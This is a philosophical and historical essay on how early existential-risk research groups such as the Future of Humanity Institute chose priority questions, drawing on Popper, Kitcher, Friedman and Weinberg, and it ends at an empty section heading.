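# Criteria for choosing priority questions in existential risk research

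## The researchers and the technologies they had to choose among

Existential risk research is the study of how humanity might go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential, and of how to prevent that. It took shape between the mid-1980s and the early 2010s in a handful of small organisations and mailing lists, many of whose members cared most about technologies that nobody had yet built. They had far more questions than people to work on them, and their choices had lasting consequences. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that closed in 2024, noted in its parting summary that AI laboratories, government agencies and academic centres now pursue topics that once barely survived at the margins of a single philosophy department.

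A priority question is one that a person or group judges worth answering before others, given limited people, money and time. A research agenda is the set of questions they commit to work on, with some order among them.

### What counts as an existential risk

The usual definition of an existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), who described it in *Existential Risks* as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom arrived at it by sorting risks by how many people they reach and how badly they hurt each person. Existential risks are both global and final. That excludes a worldwide recession, which reaches nearly everyone but allows recovery, and a genocide, which is final for its victims but doesn't reach the rest of the world.

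The words about potential widen the definition to include a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, and a world government stable enough to stop all progress permanently, even with billions of people still alive. Bostrom listed 23 scenarios, from nuclear war and engineered viruses to the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. Four are catch-all entries for dangers that nobody has thought of. He considered it misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. He called this a subjective opinion and added that even 1% would justify very serious attention because so much is at stake.

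*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of existential risk research, dates the field's beginning as a unified subject to Bostrom's paper. Physicists had warned after 1945 that nuclear weapons could cause human extinction, and in the 1980s Carl Sagan and others gave the same warning about nuclear winter, the cold and famine that soot from burning cities might cause. But these scientists mostly warned about one hazard at a time, often one from their own field, so they had little need to rank hazards. Bostrom put nuclear war, asteroids, viruses and artificial intelligence into a single category with a common measure of badness, which made it possible to ask which of them deserved attention first.

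### Three technologies that did not exist

Bostrom expected the greatest dangers of the next century or two to come from human activity, and many of the most serious from future technologies. Three of these technologies recur throughout the period.

Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, means building products with programmable machines that place molecules precisely. The physicist Richard Feynman anticipated it in a 1959 lecture, and the engineer Eric Drexler gave it its first book-length treatment in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Bostrom (2005) writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that with enough control over the arrangement of atoms, people could turn coal into diamond and sand into supercomputers, and remove tumours from healthy tissue. The same ability is dangerous because such a machine might build copies of itself. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom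 tentatively ranked the deliberate release of bacterium-sized replicators that feed on organic matter as the most likely route to sudden extinction. Designing such a replicator looked considerably easier than designing a defence against it, and the work would not need rare isotopes or large plants that inspectors could spot. It was disputed whether the machines are possible at all. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley held that non-biological assemblers are impossible.

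Whole brain emulation, which Bostrom and others at the time usually called uploading, means copying the functional structure of a brain into software that runs as the brain would. They imagined starting with a very detailed scan of one brain, perhaps from thin slices under a microscope. Software would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and combine it with computational models of each type of neuron, and a powerful computer would run the result. If this worked, a human mind could be duplicated almost instantly and run faster on better hardware. Bostrom worried that the first emulated person to become much more intelligent this way could use each gain in intelligence to find the next, pull far ahead of everyone else, stop others from following, and remake the world to suit one set of preferences.

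Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. Much of the interest in AGI concerned the machines that might follow it, which would improve their own design until they reached superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human one. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after that. Bostrom gave an example of how this could happen without malice, if a superintelligence had a badly specified goal and the power to carry it out. Its designers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

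The three technologies affected one another. Bostrom argued that superintelligence would speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive replicators and a working defence. This was one of his reasons for favouring early superintelligence. Nanotechnology arriving first would do little to make superintelligence safer, though it would greatly help uploading. The order of arrival therefore became a question in its own right, and anyone who took one of the technologies seriously had a reason to look at the other two.

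### The groups

The Foresight Institute is the oldest of the groups. Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded it in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology and work towards its safe use.

During the 1990s much of the discussion moved to e-mail. Max More and Tom Morrow had started *Extropy* magazine in 1988, and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute ("extropy" is a metaphorical opposite of entropy). Its mailing list, the extropians list, became a meeting place for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* describes the list as attracting young, well-educated American men, most of them radical libertarians. The economist Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, were regulars. According to Bostrom's history, the quality of the postings varied a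 lot, but the best were well ahead of printed books and journals on what future technologies might mean. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. In *Announcement*, a message to the transhumanist community, Bostrom (1998) wrote that the association's aim was to make transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI's own history, the founders wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had realised that giving such a machine human values was a problem in itself, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. But as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy understands it, the institute's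 main activity for several years was explaining the dangers through public writing and conferences.

The Singularity Institute was tiny. A prospective donor reviewed its tax filings in *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) and found that it had paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005, and that three donors gave a combined $323,000 in 2007, most of its public support that year. By the time the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed its staff, the institute had four full-time employees and spent around $500,000 a year.

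Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in December 2002, with Treder as president. Its founding announcement (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2003) describes it as a non-profit devoted to the safe use of molecular nanotechnology. Treder's background was in business management. The founders thought the matter urgent because they believed that nanofactories, machines that would make finished products by molecular manufacturing, might exist within a decade.

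The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford University in 2005 under Bostrom's direction. It was initially set up for three years but lasted nineteen, closing on 16 April 2024. Sandberg (2024) records in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that it had only three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years and about 40 staff at its peak, just before the Covid pandemic. Its first large project was on the ethics of human enhancement. Its work gradually settled on three interests: technologies that could change the human condition, catastrophic and existential risks, and how to think about such uncertain subjects.

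Many of the same people were involved in several of these groups. Yudkowsky was a senior associate of Foresight and announced on its news page, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, that his new organisation could take donations. A few months before founding it, he had rushed out a paper on AI design in time for a Foresight gathering, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Bostrom presented an early version of *Existential Risks* to Foresight members in April 2001, and the published paper thanks Brian Atkins, Hanson and Treder for comments. Hanson became a research associate of FHI, Sandberg joined its staff, and Drexler followed in 2011. Because of these ties, when several of the groups named the same technologies as important, their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would have been.

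### Why they had to choose

Sandberg writes that there are infinitely many potentially important questions, but only limited time and money to explore them. One of the earliest discussions at FHI was therefore about how to set research priorities. In its first years FHI had only four people, including the director, while Bostrom's 2002 list contained 19 scenarios, not counting the catch-all entries.

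Each scenario also raises many questions. To estimate the danger from nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted to know how much harder it is to design a foolproof worldwide defence than a replicator that can survive in the wild. He also asked how long governments could strictly regulate the technology and whether superintelligence would come first. These questions rest on more general ones, such as why exactly extinction would be bad and how to assign a probability to an event that would have left nobody to record it if it had ever happened.

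In an established science, a newcomer facing such a list can start from the ranking that supervisors, journals and funding bodies have already made, well or badly. Existential risk research had no such ranking. The subject spanned philosophy, computer science, physics, biology and economics, and belonged to no single discipline. Sandberg observes that academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home. FHI started with none of these. Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. He suspected the reasons were that people had only recently begun to understand the relevant technologies, that the subject was speculative and multidisciplinary, and that thinking about it is depressing.

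Sandberg's report refers to the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask scientists what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. Those questions suit a chemist, whose colleagues have settled views on what matters in the field, but the early existential risk researchers first had to work out what their field was.

Even if the researchers had declined to rank topics, they would still have been choosing among them, because whatever the members of a group of four write about is its agenda, whether or not anyone has argued for it. FHI accepted that many worthy topics were best left to others or to the future, and looked for where its own extra effort would do the most good. It later turned this approach into explicit criteria.

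### A risk, a question about it, and the answer

People arguing over priorities can easily confuse the importance of a risk, the importance of a question about that risk, and the truth of an answer. Bostrom's paper contains cases where one of these is present without another.

Another paper about an enormous risk can be worth very little. Nuclear war is second on his list of sudden disasters, but he wrote that he had nothing to add to the vast literature on preventing it. If a hostile alien civilisation destroyed a future human one, the loss would be as complete as any on the list, but he left that problem to later generations because nobody can do anything about it now.

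Before the first atomic bomb test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but the question was well worth asking. Bostrom counts this as an existential risk at the time, arguing that people have to act on the probabilities they can estimate with the knowledge they have.

CRN originally held that molecular manufacturing would almost certainly arrive by 2020. Treder (2008), in *CRN at Five Years Old*, moved the dates back by about five years, and in 2024 Sandberg still described the technology's potential as unrealised. The original forecast was wrong on the point where CRN was most confident. The missed date alone does not settle whether CRN was right to spend its few people on the question, which depends on what they could reasonably have believed in 2002 about the harm at stake and the chance of being useful.

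## Why choosing a question differs from getting the answer right

People judge a belief by whether it is true and whether the evidence supports it. A question such as "How long could governments keep nanotechnology under strict control?" makes no claim, so it is neither true nor false. A researcher who takes it up is deciding how to spend the next few months, and the way to judge that decision is to compare the good an answer could do with what else the researcher could achieve in that time.

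A question can rest on a false assumption. Asking when the first nanofactory will open assumes that one will, and if Smalley was right that molecular assemblers are impossible, no date is correct. A judgment that one question deserves priority over another can also be wrong, but its correctness depends on people and consequences, such as who would use the answer and who else is already working on it. Someone can be right about all of these and still answer the question incorrectly.

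Choosing a question also differs from forming a belief because the choice can't be put off. On most matters of fact, a person who is unsure can suspend judgement until better evidence arrives, but a researcher who is unsure what to work on still spends the working day on something. In an 1896 lecture on religious belief, the philosopher William James called this kind of choice a forced option, meaning that refusing to decide has the same practical effect as deciding one way.

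### Trivial truths and useful errors

Someone who spent a year counting the grains in heaps of sand, and checked each count, would end up with hundreds of true, well-supported beliefs about sand and no false ones. This person would have broken no rule of evidence but made a mistake in choosing what to study.

James's account of what a thinker should aim at does not cover this mistake. He held that we have two separate duties in matters of opinion, to believe truth and to avoid error. A person who cared only about avoiding error could believe nothing, while one who cared only about gaining truth would believe far too much. He thought that how we weigh the two duties is partly a matter of temperament, and he firmly rejected the mathematician W. K. Clifford's view that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. But the sand counter does well on both duties however we weigh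 them, because they concern how much risk to take in answering a question and leave open which question to answer.

Conversely, someone can ask a good question and answer it wrongly. In 1924 the physicists Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater asked how light and matter exchange energy, and proposed that total energy stays constant only on average, not in each exchange. Experiments by Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger refuted this almost at once. The philosopher Karl Popper nevertheless thought that, as an intellectual achievement, their theory might almost rank with Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom. It had led others to do an experiment that physicists learned from.

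Popper's generosity towards mistakes suits a subject in which a laboratory experiment can expose them within a year or so. Researchers who study human extinction mostly have no such experiment, and other people may act on a wrong answer before anyone corrects it. Miscounting grains of sand harms nobody, but if a respected group wrongly assured governments that no artificial replicator could survive in the wild, the result could be worse than if it had never studied the question. When a question is important, a right answer is more valuable and a wrong one more harmful, so choosing such a question is a reason to be more careful about the evidence.

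In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper wrote that scientists want not only truth but interesting truth, which is hard to come by. "Twice two equals four" is true, but it doesn't help with a difficult problem in topology. He compared the scientist to a witness in court. A judge who asks for "the whole truth" wants the relevant truth, so a witness who offers irrelevant truisms is a bad one. Even a perfectly candid witness sometimes leaves out something important because they don't realise that it bears on the case.

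Popper believed that logicians could analyse interest objectively. A statement is more informative the more possibilities it excludes, and the more it excludes, the less probable it is. He measured the content of a statement *a* as 1 − *p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is its probability before any test. "It will rain on Friday and Saturday" has more content than "it will rain on Friday", because it can be false in more ways.

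Content alone does not exclude the sand counter, though. It is extremely improbable in advance that a heap holds exactly 8,412,077 grains, so the count is rich in content by this measure. Popper avoided this result by adding that a truth becomes relevant to science only as the answer to a difficult, fertile problem of some depth, and he looked to explanatory power as a measure of depth. That is a reasonable standard for a physicist choosing between theories, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a defence against replicators is feasible, because the answer may matter a great deal even if it explains very little about nature.

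### Whether truth alone could rank questions

Many philosophers have taken cases like the sand counter as proof that inquiry must aim at something besides truth. William Alston observed that if we only wanted more truths, we could not do better than memorise telephone directories. Michael DePaul asked readers to compare two sets containing the same number of true beliefs, one made up of a well-established scientific theory and its evidence, the other of beliefs about simple sums and passing sensations. He suspected that most people would call the first set better as knowledge.

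The philosopher Nick Treanor replied in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (2012) that this popular argument is bad. He imagines an inquirer who must choose between two doors. Behind one is the distance in millimetres between two grains of sand. Behind the other is the fact that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. Everyone picks the fact about stars, and the usual conclusion is that the inquirer wants significance as well as truth.

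Treanor then changes what is behind the doors. One now hides the fact that a man called Affan has a daughter, and the other that he has a daughter and a son. The inquirer should prefer the second, but only because it contains more truth, so the preference is not evidence of any further aim. The same may hold for sand and stars. The sentence about stars includes the facts that stars form, that they form from clouds, that the clouds consist of molecular hydrogen, and much else. The sentence about sand can also be split, into three statements or five depending on the method. Grammar doesn't show how much truth a sentence contains. Bertrand Russell pointed out that even "Socrates is dead" combines two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky in mouthfuls, though sentences vary much more in how much they contain.

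If he is right, truth alone might be enough to rank questions. The best question would be the one whose answer contains the most truth, and the sand counter would be learning very little with each new sentence. Duncan Pritchard defends a related position in *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, arguing that we can treat truth as fundamental without valuing every truth equally.

The reply succeeds against the argument it was meant for, because the defenders of significance assumed, without giving a reason, that each true sentence contributes the same amount of truth. Treanor grants that their conclusion may still be correct. But his later work shows that the alternative is far from usable. In *Truth and Epistemic Value*, he compares a tourist pamphlet about a ruined Scottish castle with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The encyclopaedia obviously contains more truth, but he finds no acceptable account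 of what "more" means. It can't mean more sentences, because an editor could rewrite the encyclopaedia as one very long sentence, and it would then have fewer sentences than the pamphlet, which has 37. He also doesn't think anyone could translate the two into a perfect language with one sentence for each basic fact, since we have no reason to believe that ordinary statements break down that way.

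Even if they did, counting would fail. The pamphlet leaves out more truth than the encyclopaedia does. But if there are infinitely many truths, both leave out infinitely many, presumably infinite to the same degree, so a count would make the omissions equal. Treanor also considers measuring truth by how much a person can do after learning it, but rejects this because nobody knows how to count abilities either. He concludes that truth comes in amounts and that the amount is not a number of truths, but he offers no other measure.

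Popper faced a similar difficulty in comparing wrong answers, which can also contain more or less truth. "It always rains on Sundays" is false, but it implies that it rained last Sunday, which may be true. Popper proposed that theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has every true consequence that B has, no false consequence that B lacks, and does better than B on at least one of these counts. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory by this definition. Suppose that A is false and has a true consequence *t* that B lacks. Because A is false, it also has some false consequence *f*. Then "*f* and *t*" is a false consequence of A, and B can't share it, because B would then imply *t*. So any extra truth in A brings an extra falsehood. A similar argument shows that A can't drop one of B's falsehoods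 without also losing one of its truths. Philosophers have since proposed other definitions, but they haven't agreed on one that a research group could use to compare two projects.

A good measure of how much truth an answer contains would still not settle which questions to work on. Suppose that, before the first atomic test, a physicist put the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere at *p* = 0.001. Information theory gives the expected information in the yes-or-no answer as −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), or about 0.011 bits. The toss of a fair coin gives one bit, almost ninety times as much. Information in this sense isn't the same as Treanor's quantity of truth, but any measure based only on the content of the answer will have the same problem, because it leaves out how much depends on the answer. Everyone's life depended on whether the test would ignite the atmosphere. Such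 a measure could also give high priority to research on the dung fly, since the scholarly literature on it, whose size Bostrom envied, contains a great deal of truth.

Treanor needn't disagree, because his claim is only about epistemic value, meaning what makes one piece of knowledge better than another simply as knowledge. He sets practical value aside. Someone who thinks truth is the only aim of inquiry can still accept that people should sometimes pursue the less informative answer because more depends on it. For the groups that had to divide a few salaries among many questions, that was most of what was at issue.

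### Where significance comes from

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, came to think that the significance of a scientific question depends on people. In the 1990s he thought individual scientists contributed to a single, complete, true account of nature. He later gave this up, because it isn't clear that the idea makes sense, and nobody could attain such an account anyway. His book *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) compares sciences to maps. No map shows everything, and what mapmakers choose to show reflects what their society cares about. According to the Carnegie Council's review of the book, Kitcher holds that scientists could study endlessly many things and choose the ones that matter to people at the stage their culture has reached.

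Truth doesn't depend on our interests, even though they determine what we put on a map. A map of the London Underground is useful to passengers and useless to a geologist, but whether two stations are on the same line doesn't depend on who is asking. Kitcher argues that our most successful ways of representing the world are approximately correct.

Much of a question's significance comes from the other questions it might help answer. Before anyone had found the bacterium that causes syphilis, physicians studied how cases varied with climate and season, mainly because they hoped for a clue to the cause of the disease and perhaps to a treatment. Once they had found the bacterium, those studies lost their significance, though nobody had shown the findings to be false. Kitcher maps such dependencies in a network he calls a significance graph.

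Bostrom's questions about nanotechnology fit this pattern. The difficulty of building a worldwide defence against replicators matters because it affects how likely they are to cause extinction. If a chemist proved that nobody can build such replicators, the question about defence would no longer matter. It would matter less if a superintelligence were sure to arrive first. A list of priority questions can therefore become outdated even if it contains no mistakes.

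Kitcher counts ordinary human curiosity, as well as practical goals, among the sources of significance, which answers the objection that he leaves no room for cosmology or palaeontology. He raises a harder objection himself, which is that scientists who judged research only by how much significant truth it produced, as measured by curiosity and explanation, would approve morally suspect projects. He calls the belief that science can keep to such a standard a myth of purity, and argues that we should judge the organisation of research by all of our values together. The existential risk groups had already taken this step, since they wanted to know about extinction in order to prevent it.

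### Rules for inquiring and rules for believing

Even after someone has settled on a question, the rules for pursuing it differ from the rules for believing. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, Jane Friedman (2020) gives the example of a person in the window business who needs to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has. She stands outside Grand Central Station and counts for an hour. She could spend that hour learning other things, from the crowd around her or by drawing conclusions from what she already knows, but then she would lose count. To succeed, she has to ignore most of the evidence in front of her.

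Friedman describes a conflict between two principles. The first, a rule of inquiry she calls zetetic after the Greek word for seeking, is that if you want to figure out the answer to a question, you ought to take the necessary means to do so. The second, a familiar rule about knowledge, is that if you are in a position to come to know something, you are permitted to come to know it. During the hour of counting, the rule of inquiry forbids her to learn the colour of each passing coat, while the rule about knowledge permits it. She could comply with both by watching only the windows, since she doesn't have to use the permission. But Friedman is troubled that, if both are rules for good thinking, the same act of learning is both allowed and not allowed.

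Arianna Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, would remove the conflict by treating the rules of inquiry as practical rules, like those for catching a train. David Thorstad similarly argues in *Inquiry and the epistemic* (2021) that rules for belief and rules for inquiry answer different types of normative question. Both proposals explain why the conflict feels so mild in practice. We don't think that the window counter has reasoned badly about coats. Someone who watched the coats would have failed to do the job, but we don't think they would have believed anything without evidence.

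All three philosophers can agree that having good evidence for a statement doesn't settle whether to spend an hour learning it. But none of their rules would help someone choose the job. Friedman's rule starts from a question the person already wants to answer, and she notes the worry that a boring or evil aim may not create any requirement to pursue it. In the cases she discusses, the inquirer has good reason to want the answer, whereas the existential risk researchers had to establish for themselves that they had such a reason.

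In November 2006 FHI started a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*. According to Sandberg, it served for years as a forum on rationality and futures studies, and another forum, LessWrong, grew out of it. Writers in this circle used the terms epistemic and instrumental rationality for the division between getting an answer right and choosing a question. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Singularity Institute from 2011, explained the terms in *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*. Epistemic rationality means forming true beliefs, and follows the laws of logic and probability theory. Instrumental rationality, which members of the community also called "winning", means achieving one's goals, whatever they are. It follows decision theory, under which a person should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

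The essay gives instrumental rationality a kind of priority because it holds that the point of forming true beliefs is to help achieve one's goals. Muehlhauser mentions acquaintances who would get more of what they wanted if they spent less time studying rationality and more on their social skills. The priority is plausible in this example, which is about how to divide one's time, but claiming that people should believe whatever serves their goals would be different and far riskier. Someone who adopts a comforting estimate of extinction risk because it helps fundraising becomes less able to work out which actions would help. Instrumental rationality should guide the choice of question, but answering it is almost entirely a matter of epistemic rationality.

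### What the answers were for

If the choice of question depends on what an answer is good for, a group has to decide what it wants answers for. FHI's members had trouble agreeing on a sentence that stated their aim. In October 2005 the institute's website gave a goal about knowledge, which was to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". At a strategy meeting in 2011 the members said that "FHI is primarily about improving the future of humanity", and in 2014 they noted that perhaps the sentence should read "improving and understanding". Sandberg adds that the institute always meant to do this through research.

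Understanding the future and improving it call for different work. An institute that aims to understand the future has reason to find out why we see no extraterrestrial civilisations, even if the answer doesn't change what anyone does. If it aims to improve the future, the answer also has to lead to a better decision, perhaps through many steps. The members in 2014 apparently wanted to include both aims, and they kept "improving" first.

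By the time of that strategy meeting, FHI had already dropped a successful subject for this kind of reason. It had published many papers on the ethics of human enhancement, and academic and public interest in the topic was still strong around 2010. Nobody had refuted the papers, but the topic's likely impact over the following years had come to look minor compared with catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. Sandberg and a few others continued to work on the ethics of neuroscience while the institute's attention moved elsewhere.

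Mathematicians are now having a similar argument in public. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that it appeared a week after an AI system had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because they see solving a problem as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration within five days.

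A proxy is useful only while it tracks the thing it stands for. For generations, mathematicians who solved a famous problem almost always had to invent new ideas, which their colleagues then spent years simplifying and teaching to students. The problem was worth working on largely because of what people would learn from the attempt. If a machine produces a correct proof and nobody works to understand it, mathematicians get the same answer to the same question, but without most of what made the answer worth wanting.

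*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) appeared within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, and he thinks building on machine-checked proofs only extends this habit. He also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", since truths can be useful to people who don't understand them. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but blames the profession. Universities have long judged mathematicians by their publication lists, so he writes that it would be strange to blame machines for efficiently producing what the institutions reward.

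Nguyen's point is stronger for some questions than for others. A government that needs to know whether an engineered virus can spread through the air could use a reliable yes or no without understanding the biology. A yes or no would have been less useful for much of what FHI studied, because its members wanted concepts that would let other people think about risks nobody had yet imagined.

### Where the two tasks meet

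Choosing a question and answering it are separate tasks, but doing either badly can undermine the other. Any ranking of questions depends on beliefs about the world, which may be false. CRN's sense of urgency depended on its forecast of when nanofactories would arrive. FHI stopped working on enhancement because its members believed enhancement would have small effects in the near future. Ranking a question requires at least rough answers to several others, including what would happen if nobody worked on it.

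Mistakes in ranking questions are also harder to discover than mistakes in answering them. When a group publishes an estimate, other people can check the reasoning, and the group keeps learning about the subject. When it sets a question aside, it stops collecting evidence that might show the decision was wrong. People tend to correct the ranking of an overrated question, because those working on it eventually notice that they are making no progress or that little depends on the result. If a question is underrated, there may be nobody working on it who could notice the mistake.

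The choice of question can also influence the answer. People who study extinction usually do so because they think it would be terrible, and this may bias their estimates of how likely it is. In a 1904 essay on objectivity in social science, the sociologist Max Weber described how far values should influence research. He argued that reality is endless, so scholars can study only part of it, and they choose that part by what seems valuable or important. There is nothing unscientific in that, but the findings must then hold even for people who share none of the values behind the choice. By this standard, dread is a legitimate reason to study human extinction but is not evidence that extinction is near. It is unclear whether a field made up of people who are already worried can meet this standard.

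James would have warned against trying to fix this through indifference. He called an investigator with no interest in the result "the warranted incapable, the positive fool". He thought the most useful investigator combines an eager interest in one side of the question with an equally keen fear of deceiving himself. Treanor disputes the philosophy behind this advice, arguing in *The Proper Work of the Intellect* that gaining truth and avoiding error are not really two distinct goals. But James's description of good researchers can be accurate even if that philosophy is wrong.

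In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner raised a more serious challenge to Weber's line. He argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Scientists therefore use values to decide which answers to accept, as well as which questions to ask. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct.

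Jeffrey's advice still seems the better policy for existential risk, even if it can't remove every value judgement. Bostrom came close to following it in 2002, when he kept his estimate of the risk, at least 25%, separate from the argument that even 1% would justify concern. A reader who finds 25% far too high can still accept that argument. If he had said only that the danger was real enough to believe in, readers could not have told how much of his judgement came from the evidence and how much from the stakes.

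Finally, an answer may be true, important and harmful to have. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a hazard because of its details. Sometimes a general idea is enough, as when a government learns that a fission bomb is possible and can work out the details itself. Bostrom also described attention hazards, in which the facts are already public and the harm comes from pointing to them. Someone who wants to do damage faces a huge number of possible methods, most of them useless, and an expert who discusses the most promising ones shortens the search.

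Publishing a list of the most neglected threats to humanity can create an attention hazard, because the list could also help people who want to cause harm. In molecular manufacturing, a detailed answer to how small and hardy a replicator could be would help people design defences, but it would also help anyone trying to build the replicator. Since Bostrom thought the replicator considerably easier to design than the defence, the builders might benefit more. Researchers often can't tell how dangerous an answer is before they have it, so they have to guess when choosing the question.

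Bostrom still did not advocate secrecy, and he allowed that the best policy might be almost unlimited freedom of inquiry. Defenders need information too, and a field can't correct its mistakes if its researchers hide their reasoning. He thought the strongest argument for such a policy might itself be an information hazard, namely that people who saw others make exceptions to the norm of free inquiry would stop respecting it.

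## Three tests for a question: stakes, neglect and answerability

In a progress report of April 2006, about six months after its website appeared, FHI first wrote down how it chose questions. Sandberg quotes Bostrom's description of the agenda as "opportunistic". The institute would work on questions that were "amenable to analysis" and whose answers would do most to improve humanity's ability to navigate its future. Its 2016 mission statement was more explicit. FHI wanted to shed light on crucial considerations, which are ideas that could overturn a plan rather than adjust it, and it set three conditions for a question. The question had to be critically important for humanity's future, it had to be "unduly neglected", and FHI had to have some idea of how to get an answer or at least a useful new insight.

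A question's stakes are how much good or harm depends on the matter it is about. Its neglectedness is how little work it receives compared with what it deserves. Its answerability, which many writers call tractability, is whether known methods can give a full or useful partial answer.

The 2006 wording doesn't mention neglect, although FHI's members were already leaving some worthy topics to others. By 2016 they had spent years alongside effective altruism, a movement whose members look for ways to do the most good with limited time and money. Toby Ord, an FHI philosopher who helped start it, had shown that health programmes in poor countries differ enormously in cost-effectiveness, so a funder who doesn't compare them could easily lose 99% of the possible benefit. According to Sandberg, effective altruism influenced FHI to choose topics by how much difference its own work would make.

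### Earlier rules for choosing research

Scientists had proposed similar conditions long before FHI existed. In a 1986 talk, Hamming said that researchers at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, though success would have brought a Nobel Prize and any sum of money they wanted. He said these were not important problems because "we do not have an attack". He considered a problem important only if someone had a reasonable way to start on it.

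Hamming thus made answerability part of what "important" means. FHI kept the two separate, which has a practical advantage. If a problem can't be called important until there is a way to attack it, people have little reason to look for one. Sandberg describes much of FHI's work as exploratory. Its members checked whether a topic could be investigated at all, and tried to get a first nontrivial result that would draw other people in. When no method is known, spending a few months on this makes sense only if the stakes are high.

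Governments face the problem of choice on a larger scale. US government spending on research and development rose from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, expected science's demands to reach a limit. His essay *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963, reprinted in *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*) warns that if scientists don't choose between fields, congressional committees and budget officials will do it for them. Weinberg thought people had avoided choosing because a real choice alienates the losers, and a growing budget lets everyone put it off.

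Weinberg divided his criteria into internal ones, which come from within a field, and external ones. Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities* gives two internal criteria: whether the field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. A field could meet both and still be useless to outsiders, so Weinberg added three external criteria: technological, scientific and social merit. By scientific merit he meant mainly how much a field helps neighboring sciences. The physicist Victor Weisskopf, who disagreed with him on another point, accepted all three external criteria in Weisskopf and Weinberg's *Two open letters* (1964).

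Weinberg's criterion of readiness for exploitation is close to FHI's answerability, and his criterion of social merit is close to its stakes. He had no criterion of neglect and didn't need one, because he was asking how a government should divide its whole science budget, and a government can give more money to a deserving field that is short of it. A group of four people has to take everyone else's spending as given and ask what its own small addition would achieve.

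The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had argued a year earlier, in *The Republic of Science*, against any steering of science from outside. He compared scientists to people working together on a giant jigsaw puzzle, each watching the others and adding whichever piece has just become possible. If they all took orders from one person, they would go no faster than that person could think. Polanyi also held that discoveries are unpredictable and their practical benefits even less predictable, so an authority aiming for useful results will mostly get in the way. Alan Waterman, the retiring president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, had a similar worry. In an address also included in *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, he feared that research with a practical mission would crowd out free research, and quoted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's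 remark that researchers are guided in the end by what it is possible to learn.

Polanyi explains well how an established science can progress without a list of priorities. But his account assumes that scientists build on neighbouring work. No discipline bordered on the question of how a worldwide defence against replicators might fail, so it could have remained unanswered even if scientists followed one another's work closely. FHI also directed only its own research, so a bad choice would waste a few careers rather than a nation's science budget. Polanyi's point about unpredictability still counts against relying too heavily on answerability, since people often don't know which questions can be answered until someone has tried.

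### The size of the future

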